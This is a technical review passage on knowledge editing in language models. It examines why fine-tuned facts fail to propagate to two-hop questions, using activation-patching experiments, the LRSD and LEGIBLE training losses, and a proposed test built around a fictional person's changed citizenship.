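For ordinary language models, it is more practical to test only consequences that are beyond dispute. Once an edit makes Ines Okafor a citizen of Japan, the capital and currency of her country are "Tokyo" and "the yen" in any sensible reading, because neither depends on her citizenship. The edit doesn't settle whether she speaks Japanese or has left Porto, so those questions should stay out of the main score. The unedited model with the fact in its prompt is a useful second reference, since it has the same background knowledge. If it also fails to draw a conclusion, the edited model's failure isn't clearly due to the update.

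Slocum and colleagues reduce the ambiguity in another way, by spelling out some of the consequences in the universe context. If gravity follows an inverse cube law, for instance, the context can specify whether the length of the year changes. This gives the judge a clearer standard, but it also puts more of the tested consequences into the training text, leaving less for the model to infer.

### A test for Ines Okafor

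Suppose a developer wants to know whether a method that generates training text has made the new citizenship usable. One person can't provide a meaningful accuracy, so the test needs about 200 people who move from one country to another. For each of them it would go as follows:

1. Ask the unedited model about the capital, currency and telephone calling code of both the old and the new country. Keep only the people for whom it knows all of these. Then ask for the same things through the person's name, with the original citizenship, to measure how often the model can combine two facts it already has.
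2. Generate the method's training text. Make a second version without any sentence that mentions a currency or a calling code, and fill the gap with paraphrases of the inserted fact, so that both versions have the same length.
3. Train one copy of the model on the full text, one on the reduced text, and one on paraphrases alone.
4. Ask every copy the questions below, first for direct answers and then with written reasoning. Ask the unedited model too, with the inserted fact in its prompt.

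The table lists the direct answers predicted for the copy trained on the reduced text. The last column applies if the name has become a cue for anything Japanese, a possibility that Padmanabhan and colleagues' ablations did not rule out.

| Question | Only prompt coverage has grown | The model represents her as a citizen of Japan | Her name is a cue for anything Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the country she is a citizen of | Tokyo | Tokyo | Tokyo |
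| Currency of that country | Euro, or "Japan" | Yen | Yen |
| Calling code of that country | 351, or "Japan" | 81 | 81 |
| Currency of the country Porto is in, asked about as her home town | Euro | Euro | Yen |
| Currency of another Portuguese novelist's country | Euro | Euro | Euro |

The capital is in the training text, so asking about it can't distinguish between the explanations. Questions about the currency and the calling code can distinguish prompt coverage from the other two, and the question about Ines Okafor's home town can distinguish a representation of her citizenship from a loose association with Japan. If the model also answers "yen" for the other novelist, the update has spread too widely, and its answers about Okafor are weak evidence of propagation.

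Shi's results suggest rough accuracies for models of about 8 billion parameters. If the method only adds prompt coverage, the copy trained on the reduced text should do no better on currencies and calling codes than the copy trained on paraphrases, perhaps 20% to 30%, while the copy trained on the full text should do much better. If the method changes how the model represents people's citizenship, the sentences missing from the reduced text should make little difference. The copies trained on the reduced and full texts should then both come close to the rate at which the model combines facts it already knew, around 50%. With 200 people, the standard error of each accuracy is at most about 3.5 points, small enough to distinguish these outcomes.

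The results may well fall in between. The difference in results between the full and the reduced text would then measure how much the method depends on prompt coverage, and the difference between the reduced text and the paraphrases would measure how far the fact propagates to consequences the training text never mentioned.

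## Where inside the model do the new facts end up?

The test proposed for Ines Okafor's citizenship relies only on the model's answers. Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, or overwrite one and see whether the answer changes. Two papers from 2026 did this for facts that fine-tuning had put into the weights. In both, replacing a hidden state partway through the layers often corrected a wrong two-hop answer. Dai and colleagues argue that the fact ends up in layers where the second hop can't use it. Shi argues instead that fine-tuning stores the fact in the wrong form, as a word to output rather than as an entity linked to the model's other knowledge.

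### Near-perfect recall and little use

Dai and colleagues took their facts from two large knowledge graphs, one biomedical and one about academic papers. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most 6% of a sample of questions about these facts. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 facts, written as questions and answers. One question is which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo (IGFBP3), and another is which drug targets IGFBP3 (Mecasermin). The chaining question, which was not in the training data, is which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in the embryo.

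Six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters recalled 97.4% to 99.8% of the individual facts, but answered only 4.6% to 18.2% of chaining questions correctly. The models did much better when the answer to a new question was also the answer to the training questions behind it. For example, the protein ALB is a carrier for two drugs, the training data has a separate question for each drug, and the new question is which protein is a carrier for both. The models answered 77.4% to 98.2% of such questions correctly.

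Inserting many facts at once accounts for some of the gap. When a run inserted only the facts behind a single chaining question, four smaller models answered 30% to 33% of these questions correctly after LoRA training. Training all the weights raised this to about 60% for the two Qwen models but didn't help the two Llama models. The scoring was also more lenient in these runs. Accuracy stayed between 8% and 18% as the number of inserted facts rose from 100 to 10,000.

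### Copying a state from one layer to another

To find out whether the model had the missing information somewhere, Dai and colleagues used a form of activation patching that they call self-patching:

1. Run the fine-tuned model on the chaining question and save the hidden states at the tokens of the first entity ("embryo") after every layer.
2. Run the same question again, and at one layer, the target, overwrite those states with the ones saved from another layer, the source.
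3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and check the answer.
4. Repeat this for every combination of source and target.

The patch adds no outside information, because both states come from the same model answering the same question. Biran and colleagues had copied late states back into earlier layers in the same way. Self-patching also copies early states into later layers.

Self-patching multiplied chaining accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2, depending on the model and the knowledge graph. On the biomedical facts, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 12.4% to 50.4%. A question counts as recovered if any combination of layers produces the right answer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so each question gets 784 attempts. Picking the successful one requires knowing the answer, so the model couldn't reach this accuracy by itself. Dai and colleagues therefore treat the results as an upper bound on what relocating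 the states could achieve.

The combinations that worked best copied from either early or late layers into the middle ones. The late sources would be expected if the model works out the bridge entity too late for the second hop. The early sources don't fit that explanation, and Dai and colleagues conclude that the useful information exists both early and late but isn't available to the computation in the middle. Copying into the last layers never helped, probably because by then the model has already moved the relevant information to the last token of the prompt.

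They also repeated the scan during training, in runs that inserted the facts behind one question. In 73% of the Llama-3.1-8B runs and 63% of the Qwen2.5-7B runs in which the model eventually answered the chaining question, at least one patch fully restored the answer when the model first recalled the facts. Without a patch, the models answered correctly at that point in only 12% and 5% of these runs. With further training, more combinations worked, until the model needed no patch. In the unsuccessful runs, the number of working combinations stopped growing before the model reached that stage, as one would expect once the training loss is close to zero.

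### What the controls rule out

Almost any disturbance might occasionally produce the right answer, especially with hundreds of attempts. Dai and colleagues therefore also patched in the state of an unrelated entity from another question. The table gives chaining accuracy in percent on the biomedical facts:

| Model | No patch | Written reasoning | Unrelated entity's state | Self-patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
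| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 15.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 18.4 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 19.4 | 50.4 |

Copying in unrelated states helped a little, so some of the recovery comes from disturbing the model. However, the control copied each unrelated state only into the layer it came from, which gives 28 attempts per question on the largest model instead of 784. Part of the difference between the last two columns could therefore come from the number of attempts.

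Moving the patch to other tokens is a better control, since repeated attempts should raise the success rate at a random token as much as at the entity's name. In runs where Qwen2.5-7B had learned the facts but never answered the chaining question, patching at the entity's name succeeded 64.1% of the time, compared with 13.6% at a random token and 19.9% at the words for either relation. Patching at the end-of-text token succeeded 40.3% of the time, so the entity's name isn't the only place that matters.

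Dai and colleagues also took the source state from the single-fact question about the embryo instead of the chaining question. Mostly the same combinations of layers worked (the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.80). The useful state is therefore already present when the model simply recalls the fact.

The comparison with written reasoning is less informative because self-patching was credited for its best attempt, while the model had to reason its way to the answer without such help. The scoring also rejected any reasoned output that lacked the label "Answer:". Self-patching's higher scores therefore don't show that moving a state is more effective than writing down the intermediate step.

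### Where the second hop reads its bridge

Shi studied a situation closer to Ines Okafor's, in which an edit gives someone a new country and the model already knows that country's capital. He first ran two experiments to locate the layers in which an unedited model uses the bridge.

In the first, the prompt is something like "The capital of the country of citizenship of Ines Okafor is". At "Okafor", the last token of the description, Shi replaced the hidden state after a chosen layer with the state the model forms at the country's name in "This is about Portugal", then let the later layers run. On 200 two-hop chains, Qwen2.5-7B answered 6% correctly without the replacement and up to 20% with it in layers 2 to 10. The benefit faded in later layers. Naming the country in the prompt gave only 34%, because Shi kept chains whose second fact the model might not know. Replacing the state helped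 much more with an invented relation, "holiday destination", that he had trained into Qwen3-4B. It raised accuracy from 10% to 80% in layers 8 to 16, but gave at most 17% from layer 24 onwards.

The second experiment used chains that the model already answered correctly. Shi blocked all later tokens from attending to the bridge token, starting at a chosen layer and continuing through every layer above it. Blocking from the early layers removed 40% to 48% of the correct answers, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking from layer 22 removed 14%, and blocking from layer 24 removed only 1%. The model therefore starts using the bridge early and keeps using it until about layer 24, so a bridge entity that first appears after layer 10 is unavailable to some of the layers that would normally use it.

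More than half of the correct answers stayed correct even with the early blocks. In those cases, either enough information had already left the bridge token, or the model had another route to the answer, like the direct route from Dallas to Austin that Lindsey and colleagues found.

### How far fine-tuning moves the bridge

Shi then fine-tuned the models on new facts and measured how closely the bridge in each test question resembled the new entity. Let h be the hidden state at the bridge, such as at the end of "the country of citizenship of Ines Okafor". Let e be the unedited model's state at the same layer when it reads "Japan" in "This is about Japan". The distance is

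d = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

The distance d is 0 if the states are identical. If the state vectors have the same length, d equals 2 − 2 cos α, where α is the angle between them, so a distance of 0.70 corresponds to a cosine of 0.65.

At layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, plain fine-tuning and CaKE, which adds practice questions for each hop, both left the bridge slightly further from the new entity than it was before the edit. The median distance over 154 bridge questions was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. Even so, the models Shi edited could state 97% to 100% of the new facts.

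An increase in distance could mean only that training had shifted all the hidden states, so Shi also checked whether the bridge was closer to the new entity or the old one. At layer 24, it was closer to the new one in 23% of questions before the edit and in 37% or 38% after plain fine-tuning or CaKE. Training had some effect, but in most questions the bridge was still closer to the old entity. This matches some of the errors. After an edit that moved the origin of gelato from Italy to Portugal, models trained with either method still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated.

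These measurements cover only a few of the training methods. Besides plain fine-tuning and CaKE, Shi tested a small version of Gao and colleagues' self-distillation method. He reports that it didn't move the bridge towards the new entity in the relevant layers either. Neither Shi nor Dai and colleagues tested deductive closure training or Padmanabhan and colleagues' 2023 distillation method. Like CaKE, deductive closure training fine-tunes on generated text with the ordinary loss, so it may well leave the bridge unchanged too. The effect of the 2023 distillation method is harder to guess, because its ablations suggested that it ties new information to the entity's name.

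### Repairing the bridge and breaking it again

If the model fails because of the bridge, replacing the bridge's state should correct the answer. Shi tested this on 213 bridge questions, written as sentences to complete. In models trained with plain fine-tuning, CaKE or one of the other methods he compared, he overwrote the bridge's state at a single layer with the unedited model's state for the new entity. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20% on any of the three models, so the gain depended on which entity was inserted.

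Shi inserted a state taken from a sentence containing the word "Japan", so the repair gives the model the result of the first hop. It shows that the second hop still works, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned model had a usable representation of Japan anywhere.

Shi concludes that the second hop is intact and only the bridge is wrong. The first half of that is a little too strong, as a comparison with unedited models shows (accuracy in percent):

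| Model | Edited, new entity's state inserted | Unedited, new entity's state inserted | Unedited, original facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54–55 | 68 | 51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 35–45 | 57 | 43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45–51 | 58 | 45 |

With the same state inserted, the edited models scored 7 to 22 points lower than the unedited ones. Fine-tuning must have damaged something besides the bridge, though the bridge accounts for most of the failure on Qwen2.5-7B.

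Shi also ran the experiment in reverse on models trained with his own method, LEGIBLE, which pulls the bridge's state towards the new entity. Putting the old entity's state back lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%. These models' correct answers therefore depended largely on the bridge's state rather than on a separately memorised answer to each question.

The last two columns of the table show that inserting the entity's state also improves on a model's ordinary performance on facts from pretraining. Shi studied this using 1,302 facts about who wrote which work, all of which Qwen2.5-7B could recall. He used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state into the words the model would say if no layers followed. At the end of "[title] was written by", the author was among the top ten words for 78% of the works. At the bridge in "The person who wrote [title] died in", the author was among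 the top ten for at most 0.1% of the works at every layer from 8 to 26. Replacing the bridge's state with the author's raised two-hop accuracy from 27% to 39%. The bridge's original state may still have represented the author, because a state can represent a person without making the model likely to say the name next. Biran and colleagues could often decode the bridge entity with a different method.

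### Changing the bridge without training on consequences

The position of the bridge also helps predict which questions a given method gets right. Shi sorted the questions by whether the bridge was closer to the new entity than to the old one in most of the layers that use it. Models trained with plain fine-tuning, CaKE or an auxiliary loss on the bridge correctly answered 36% to 45% of the questions where the bridge was closer to the new entity, and 14% to 24% of the rest. This is only a correlation, since some edits may be easier for the model in every respect. Together with the repair experiment, though, it suggests that the bridge's position affects accuracy even within one method.

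AlphaEdit uses no text about consequences, yet after an AlphaEdit edit on Qwen2.5-7B, the bridge was closer to the new entity in 68% of layers 2 to 24, compared with about half after plain fine-tuning. AlphaEdit also did much better than fine-tuning on bridge questions. When Shi weakened his own loss until it moved the bridge about as far as AlphaEdit does, accuracy was nearly the same, at 51% against 53%.

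This is the clearest evidence so far that an update can propagate by changing an entity representation. AlphaEdit can't have directly supplied the answer to the question about the capital of Ines Okafor's country, because Tokyo appears nowhere in what it inserts. AlphaEdit's success fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, because it changes the early MLPs that add a person's attributes at the name. That would also explain why it fails when the question doesn't contain the name.

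### One state for Japan in every context

For the second hop to work, the internal state that "Ines Okafor's country" produces must resemble the one the model already uses for Japan. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed such a resemblance develop in an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on 40,000 random facts about made-up symbols. The training data included all the single facts, but the two-hop questions in it used only 95% of them.

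They tested whether states for the same entity were interchangeable. In the running example, suppose the model has learned that Okafor is a citizen of Japan and that Mount Fuji is in Japan. They would take the state for Japan from the Mount Fuji fact and put it into the two-hop question about the capital of Okafor's country, at layer 5, where the bridge forms. If the model still answers "Tokyo", the two states are interchangeable.

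Early in training they weren't, even though the model had already memorised the two-hop answers in its training data. This replacement then succeeded more often as accuracy on new two-hop questions rose. This happened first for facts that had appeared in two-hop training and later for facts that had appeared only on their own, most of which the model could use as a first hop by the end.

When the model answers a single question about the capital of Japan, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers process the first hop, so the upper layers have to find the capital. They learned to do this only for facts that had served as second hops in training. To confirm the difference, Zhang and colleagues blocked attention to the preceding entity or bridge in layers 6 to 8. This barely affected accuracy on single facts but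 reduced two-hop accuracy to nearly zero.

The Okafor question has a new first hop and a familiar second one, a combination this small model could learn. In Dai and colleagues' chains, both facts were new and the model had seen each only on its own, so even a perfect bridge might not have been enough. Balesni and colleagues found the same contrast in full-sized language models. Some of the gap Dai and colleagues measured may therefore come from the second hop.

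### Wrong place or wrong form?

In the papers by Shi and by Dai and colleagues, models recall facts almost perfectly but do poorly on two-hop questions. Both papers also report that the second hop can use a state only if it is in the right layers, and that a model can often complete the second hop once a suitable state is there. They disagree about whether fine-tuning has already produced such a state.

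Self-patching takes its replacement from the same failed run, so if it works, the fine-tuned model must already have contained the necessary information. That would support the idea that the information was stored in the wrong place. Shi instead takes his replacement from a model processing the word "Japan", and his measurements show that after fine-tuning, the bridge's representation usually differs from Japan's in the layers that matter. On his account, the model has learned to produce a word at the end of a particular prompt, and moving that information to another layer wouldn't make it represent an entity.

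The two accounts may each be right about their own experiments. Dai and colleagues inserted obscure facts with no earlier answer to displace, whereas Shi's edits had to overcome an old fact, such as Portuguese citizenship, that could still determine the bridge. Self-patching is also scored generously, which makes it hard to say how often the misplaced information is usable. Running self-patching on Shi's questions, with a single source and target layer chosen in advance on other questions, would compare the accounts directly. The fact was in the wrong place if a late state from the fine-tuned model then produced "Tokyo", and in the wrong form if only the state from reading "Japan" did.

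### When the problem is the end of the question

Some failures of recall have little to do with the entity. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small language model, on the capitals of invented countries. First, one copy was trained on facts written only as statements, while the other was also trained on them in four other forms, such as questions and commands. Both were then trained identically on new facts, all written as statements. Both copies completed "The capital of X is" almost perfectly. Given "- Capital of X:", a form that neither had been trained on, the copy first trained only on statements scored 0% and the other scored 97.7%.

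The researchers then took the copy that scored 0% and replaced the hidden state at the last token before the answer with one from the statement form. Accuracy rose to 96.3%. The reverse replacement lowered accuracy on the statement form from 99.7% to 2.3%. Replacing the state at the country's name had no effect. A state taken from a question about another country, or even about a currency, worked almost as well, so the state didn't contain the fact itself. It seems to have enabled the model to retrieve whatever fact it had about the country.

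A model can therefore fail on a reworded question even though it has stored the fact, so such a failure is poor evidence about the entity representation. In the test for Ines Okafor, the questions about capitals, currencies and calling codes should all end the same way, so that differences in wording aren't mistaken for differences in propagation.

Practice also carried over here, though it didn't for reversals or chains of two new facts. Training on currencies in another question form raised later accuracy on capitals from 1.2% to 94.4%, averaged over two unseen forms. A model can evidently learn a question form from some facts and apply it to others. Qwen2.5-1.5B already scored 60.3% on the form with the dash before any intervention, so stronger models probably need less of this practice.

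### What the model represents before training

The results of fine-tuning also depend on what is in the hidden states beforehand. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, gave each answer to a familiar question an arbitrary label. For example, if Europe's label is "crab" and Asia's is "zebra", then Paris is labelled "crab". They fine-tuned models on the labels of some places, without mentioning continents, and tested them on other places. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris should also give "crab" for Munich if it has connected the labels with what it knows about continents.

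Before this training, they fitted a linear probe to the hidden states at the subjects' names. This is a simple classifier that scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If it gives "Europe" the highest score for the state at "Munich", the city's continent is linearly readable there.

Across 70 relations, the probe's accuracy strongly predicted how well the new labels generalised. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of 11 models, and between 0.70 and 0.82 after controlling for the model's recall of the original facts, the number of subjects and answers, and how common the subjects are in text. Recall was a weaker predictor, at 0.63 to 0.74. The probe also predicted some of the models' errors. When the researchers translated the errors back into the original answers, 21.5% matched one of the probe's top three guesses, compared with 8.8%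 when they shuffled the errors. So a model may reliably recall a fact but be unable to build on it if the fact isn't readily available at the entity's name.

Mehri and Schütze trained on many examples of each new relation and didn't test two-hop questions or compare training objectives. Their result is also a correlation, so it doesn't show that making a fact linearly readable would improve generalisation. If the pattern does extend to inserted facts, Ines Okafor's new citizenship should propagate best to the facts about Japan that a probe can already read from the model's state for the country. A developer could check which facts those are before any training.

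## Can a training objective target the entity representation directly?

Inserting the state for "Japan" at "Ines Okafor's country" corrected many of the fine-tuned models' answers, but the researcher had to insert it again for every question. A training objective could instead change the weights so that the right state forms there without help. Methods of this kind add a term to the fine-tuning loss:

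L = L_LM + w · D(h, target)

L_LM is the usual loss on the text, h is a hidden state at a chosen token and layer, D measures its distance from a target vector, and w sets how much that distance counts. The added term can keep changing the weights after the model has memorised the sentence, when L_LM barely changes them. The methods differ mainly in what they use as the target.

### Pulling the bridge towards a word

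Balesni and colleagues tried this with Llama 3 8B and their invented chains of facts (Russ is married to Hay, who was born in Showing). The ordinary loss scores only the final answer, so it is equally low whether the model chained two facts or memorised the result. They therefore added a loss on the intermediate step, applied after layer 10 of 32 at the last token of the phrase that describes the bridge entity. With e₂ for the bridge entity's name, they tested two versions:

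- **Logit-lens loss:** −log p(e₂), where p = softmax(W_U · RMSNorm(h)). The model's own output layer, W_U, converts the state into a probability for every word, and the loss falls as "Hay" becomes more likely. The target is the word as an output.
- **Embed-lens loss:** −cos(W_E e₂, h). W_E e₂ is the vector that enters the first layer when "Hay" appears in a prompt, and the loss falls as h turns towards it. The target is the word as an input.

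Neither loss raised direct two-hop accuracy above chance. The added loss fell to zero on the chains whose two-hop questions were in the training data but stayed close to its chance level on the test chains, so the model had learned to form the bridge only for the people in those training questions. These results don't show what happens when the loss acts on the fact being inserted, which is how Shi later used it.

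Balesni and colleagues also tested whether the facts were stored in the wrong order across the layers. They trained the first-hop facts into layers 0 to 12 only and the second-hop facts into layers 12 to 24, so that the second lookup could follow the first. Accuracy was still at chance. They suggest that a vector that leads the model to output "Hay" may not work for looking up facts about Hay. Shi later gave a similar diagnosis.

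### Pulling the middle layers towards the late ones

Dai and colleagues took their target from the model itself. Their patching experiments had suggested that the middle layers lack information present elsewhere in the network, so their method, layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), pulls an entity's middle-layer state towards its own later state:

L_LRSD = (1/|T|) Σᵢ ‖hᵢ^mid − sg(hᵢ^late)‖² / ‖hᵢ^late‖²

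T is the set of tokens that name the entity, such as "embryo" in "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?". The middle layer is halfway up the network, and the late layer is three quarters of the way up. The stop-gradient, sg, treats the late state as a fixed target, so this term changes only the layers up to the middle one. The training data contains single facts and no questions that require chaining facts together.

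With a weight of 1 on this term, accuracy on chaining questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% on Qwen2.5-3B, a relative gain of about 95%. On two small Llama 3.2 models, it rose from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%, a relative gain of about 20%. LRSD beat plain fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons with matched random seeds, and the models still recalled about 98% of the inserted facts. Even the best model got more than 80% of the chaining questions wrong.

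The controls on Qwen2.5-3B give mixed support to the idea behind the method. Applying the same loss to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, so the position matters. But pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 worked about as well (15.9%) as pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 (15.3%), so the benefit doesn't depend specifically on moving information from later layers to earlier ones. This agrees with the patching result that early states also help when copied into the middle layers.

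On chaining questions, LRSD also reduced the relative distance between the entity's middle and late states from 0.34–0.71 to about 0.001, which means the layers in between had almost stopped changing the entity's state. Those layers presumably do something useful for other facts, but Dai and colleagues measured recall of the inserted facts and not locality.

### Pulling the bridge towards Japan

In Shi's method, LEGIBLE, the target is the state that the unedited model forms when it reads the new entity's name. For Ines Okafor it works like this:

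1. Write the inserted fact as a sentence with six paraphrases, and train on them with the ordinary loss.
2. Ask the model what the answer to a citizenship question is to the person, with a few examples from other relations. It might reply "country of citizenship; nationality". This gives four descriptions, including "the country of citizenship of Ines Okafor" and "Ines Okafor's nationality".
3. Run the unedited model on "This is about Japan" and save the hidden state at "Japan" after layer t. Call it e.
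4. While training on the sentences, also pull the state at the end of each description towards e.
5. Choose three other people, and hold the states at the end of their descriptions where the unedited model had them.

With h for the edited model's state after layer t, h⁰ for the unedited model's, d for a description of Okafor's country and d′ for a description of another person's, the two added losses are:

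L_read = ‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖², averaged over the descriptions

L_keep = ‖h(d′) − h⁰(d′)‖² / ‖h⁰(d′)‖², averaged over the other people

L = L_LM + 3 (L_read + L_keep)

L_read is the distance Shi used to measure how far fine-tuning moves the bridge. On the test questions at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B, it was 0.79 after plain fine-tuning and 0.16 after LEGIBLE. If the vectors have equal lengths, these distances correspond to cosines of about 0.61 and 0.92 between the bridge and "Japan".

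The model trains on phrases that describe her country but on no facts about Japan, so Tokyo and the yen never appear in this procedure. This leaves much less doubt about prompt coverage than there is with methods that generate consequences.

The choice of layer matters somewhat. Shi applies the loss at the layer where the second hop stops using the bridge, layer 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B. When he applied it at layer 10 instead, near where the second hop starts using the bridge, the bridge's representation drifted away again in later layers (to a distance of 0.56 by layer 24) and accuracy fell to 57–59%. Applying the loss late works better because training also changes the layers below.

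The descriptions also have to end on words that refer only to the bridge. An early version used phrases like "the continent where X is located", and the edited model then sometimes answered "located".

### Results on bridge questions

Shi compared LEGIBLE with the other losses on the 213 bridge questions from MQuAKE. Each cell gives accuracy on those questions, then the share of correct answers that survived for other subjects of the same relation and for unrelated facts, all in percent:

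| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 30 / 42 / 83 | 30 / 26 / 65 | 30 / 33 / 75 |
| Embed-lens loss | 26 / 31 / 75 | 15 / 9 / 54 | 20 / 22 / 64 |
| Logit-lens loss | 29 / 41 / 82 | 26 / 16 / 57 | 30 / 38 / 80 |
| LRSD | 23 / 16 / 55 | 11 / 3 / 7 | 25 / 14 / 47 |
| LEGIBLE | 71 / 66 / 92 | 62 / 46 / 79 | 63 / 62 / 92 |
| Model's own knowledge | 54 / – / – | 51 / – / – | 52 / – / – |

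LEGIBLE at least doubled the accuracy of plain fine-tuning on all three models. The result held under the checks that reduced other methods' scores. Without the 31 questions whose answers leaked into the training text, LEGIBLE scored 66%, 57% and 57%. Under the strict scoring rule it scored 50%, 45% and 53%, while no other loss in the table scored above 23%. About a quarter of the test questions contain one of the trained descriptions word for word, and LEGIBLE did about as well on the rest. Its accuracy on the full mix of two-hop questions, including those whose answer is the inserted object, was 79% to 83%.

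Surprisingly, a model can use an inserted fact more reliably than the facts it learned in pretraining. The bridges that pretraining produces are evidently imperfect, since inserting the right entity's state had also raised an unedited model's accuracy. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to repeat his experiment of retraining Qwen2.5-7B on first-hop facts it had already learned. Plain fine-tuning had lowered accuracy on questions with unseen relations from 75% to 57%, but LEGIBLE raised it to 89%. The improvement was confined to the facts in the training data. After Shi retrained the model on 120 facts of one relation, its accuracy on other facts of that relation was 56%, compared with 54% before.

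The advantage also held on other tests:

- **RippleEdits.** On Compositionality I, which consists of bridge questions, LEGIBLE scored 63%, 49% and 56% on the three models. CaKE scored 31%, 29% and 29%.
- **Invented people linked to real things.** This is Balesni and colleagues' test with one new fact and one familiar one. Llama-3-8B scored 49% after LEGIBLE, 17% after plain fine-tuning, and at most 22% with either lens loss. When the question named the real entity outright, it scored 67%. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% after LEGIBLE and 11% after plain fine-tuning.
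- **A larger model.** Qwen2.5-14B scored 78% on the MQuAKE bridge questions, compared with 61% for its own knowledge and 42% after CaKE.

The test with invented people is useful because they have no earlier country or favourite bridge to displace, so LEGIBLE's gain doesn't come only from overcoming old answers. The test is also useful because each training run inserted 20 facts together.

Locality is still poor. LEGIBLE kept more of the model's other answers than the other losses did, but it lost 34% to 54% of the correct answers about other subjects of the same relation, depending on the model. If some of the wrong answers are "Japan", the inserted citizenship has spread to other people. AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% of the same answers. Adding the L_keep term to a version with hand-written descriptions raised the share of these answers that survived from 32% to 47% on Qwen2.5 and from 8% to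 30% on Llama-3. Holding 30 other subjects fixed instead of three raised the share from 64% to 80% on a small development set, with no loss of accuracy on its bridge questions.

### Changing only the target

LEGIBLE differs from plain fine-tuning in several ways at once. It has extra phrases, an extra loss and a term that protects other subjects, and any of these might have caused the gain. The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Shi kept the phrases, the layer, the weight, the distance formula and the protective term, and changed only the vector towards which training pulls the bridge. The ranges cover the three models:

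| Target for "Ines Okafor's country" | Accuracy on bridge questions |
|---|---|
| State at "Japan" in "This is about Japan" | 62–71% |
| State of a model about to repeat the name "Japan" | 49–67% |
| State at the bridge when the inserted fact is in the prompt | 25–32% |
| Input vector for "Japan" | 25–27% |
| Output vector for "Japan" | 22–23% |
| State at the name of an unrelated entity | 15–23% |

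Plain fine-tuning scored 30%, so most of these targets lowered accuracy. The most important control is the unrelated entity, whose state is as natural for the network as the state for "Japan". Training applies the same pressure in the same places, yet accuracy fell with this target. The gain must therefore come from what the target represents.

Shi interprets the table as a contrast between an entity the model has read and a word it is about to output. The second row doesn't fit this contrast neatly. Shi obtained its target by giving the model a prompt that states a name and then asks for it again, and saving the state just before the answer. That state makes the model output "Japan" almost every time, but it also works fairly well as a bridge. Shi's explanation is that the state encodes both the entity Japan, as the model read it, and the upcoming word, while the output vector encodes only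 the word. However, the output vector may never occur naturally in that layer, even after rescaling to a normal length, which could partly explain why it fails.

The result most relevant to context distillation is for the model with the fact in its prompt. This model answers such questions much better, but its state at the bridge resembled the new entity in only 36% to 44% of the relevant layers. When "Japan" is in the prompt, later tokens can get information about it directly from that word, so the phrase "her country" may not need to represent Japan. This would explain why copying the teacher's state at that position accomplishes nothing. That failure doesn't rule out distillation in general, which trains the student to match the teacher's predictions without constraining its hidden states.

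Two further checks make it less likely that the comparison depends on a lucky setting. On separate two-hop chains, Shi tried five weights for the lens losses, from 0.01 to 10, and none gave accuracy above 34%. For LEGIBLE, accuracy rose with the weight, from 30% at 0 to 51% at 0.1, 63% at 0.3, 66% at 1 and 71% at 3, while the bridge moved steadily closer to the new entity. At a weight of 10, accuracy and the bridge's closeness to the new entity had both levelled off.

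### Why LRSD helped in one study and hurt in another

LRSD nearly doubled accuracy on Dai and colleagues' Qwen models but did worse than plain fine-tuning in Shi's tests. Shi used the released configuration, so an obvious mistake in the settings is unlikely. However, the two studies tested the method on different tasks.

The second hop is probably the most important difference. Dai and colleagues inserted both facts in each chain, and LRSD acted on both training questions, at "embryo" in one and at the gene IGFBP3 in the other. The model was therefore learning to look up facts about IGFBP3 while LRSD changed the gene's middle-layer states, so the lookup could adapt to the new states. In Shi's tests, the model had learned the capital of Japan in pretraining, and that lookup depends on the states Japan normally has. LRSD pulls the middle state at "Ines Okafor" towards the late state at her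 name, and there is no particular reason for that late state to resemble Japan's usual states.

Another possible reason comes from Zhang and colleagues' small transformers, whose upper layers couldn't perform a second hop with facts that had appeared only on their own. Recurrent-style training, which lets the model reuse the same circuitry, improved such cases substantially. LRSD might do something similar by making middle and late states alike, but nobody has tested this. If so, it would help with the new second facts in Dai and colleagues' work but do little for the familiar ones in Shi's.

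The training runs were also very different. Dai and colleagues trained one LoRA adapter (a small set of added weights) on 1,000 facts, in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Shi trained a separate adapter for each edit, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, making 40 passes over seven sentences. With so little text, nothing prevents a strong loss on one name from distorting the rest of the model, which may be why Llama-3 kept only 7% of its correct answers to unrelated questions after LRSD. Dai and colleagues also required an exact match when scoring, while Shi accepted the answer anywhere in the output. Running LRSD on Shi's edits with many facts in one adapter, and LEGIBLE on Dai and colleagues' biomedical facts, would show which difference matters.

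### The same pattern across methods

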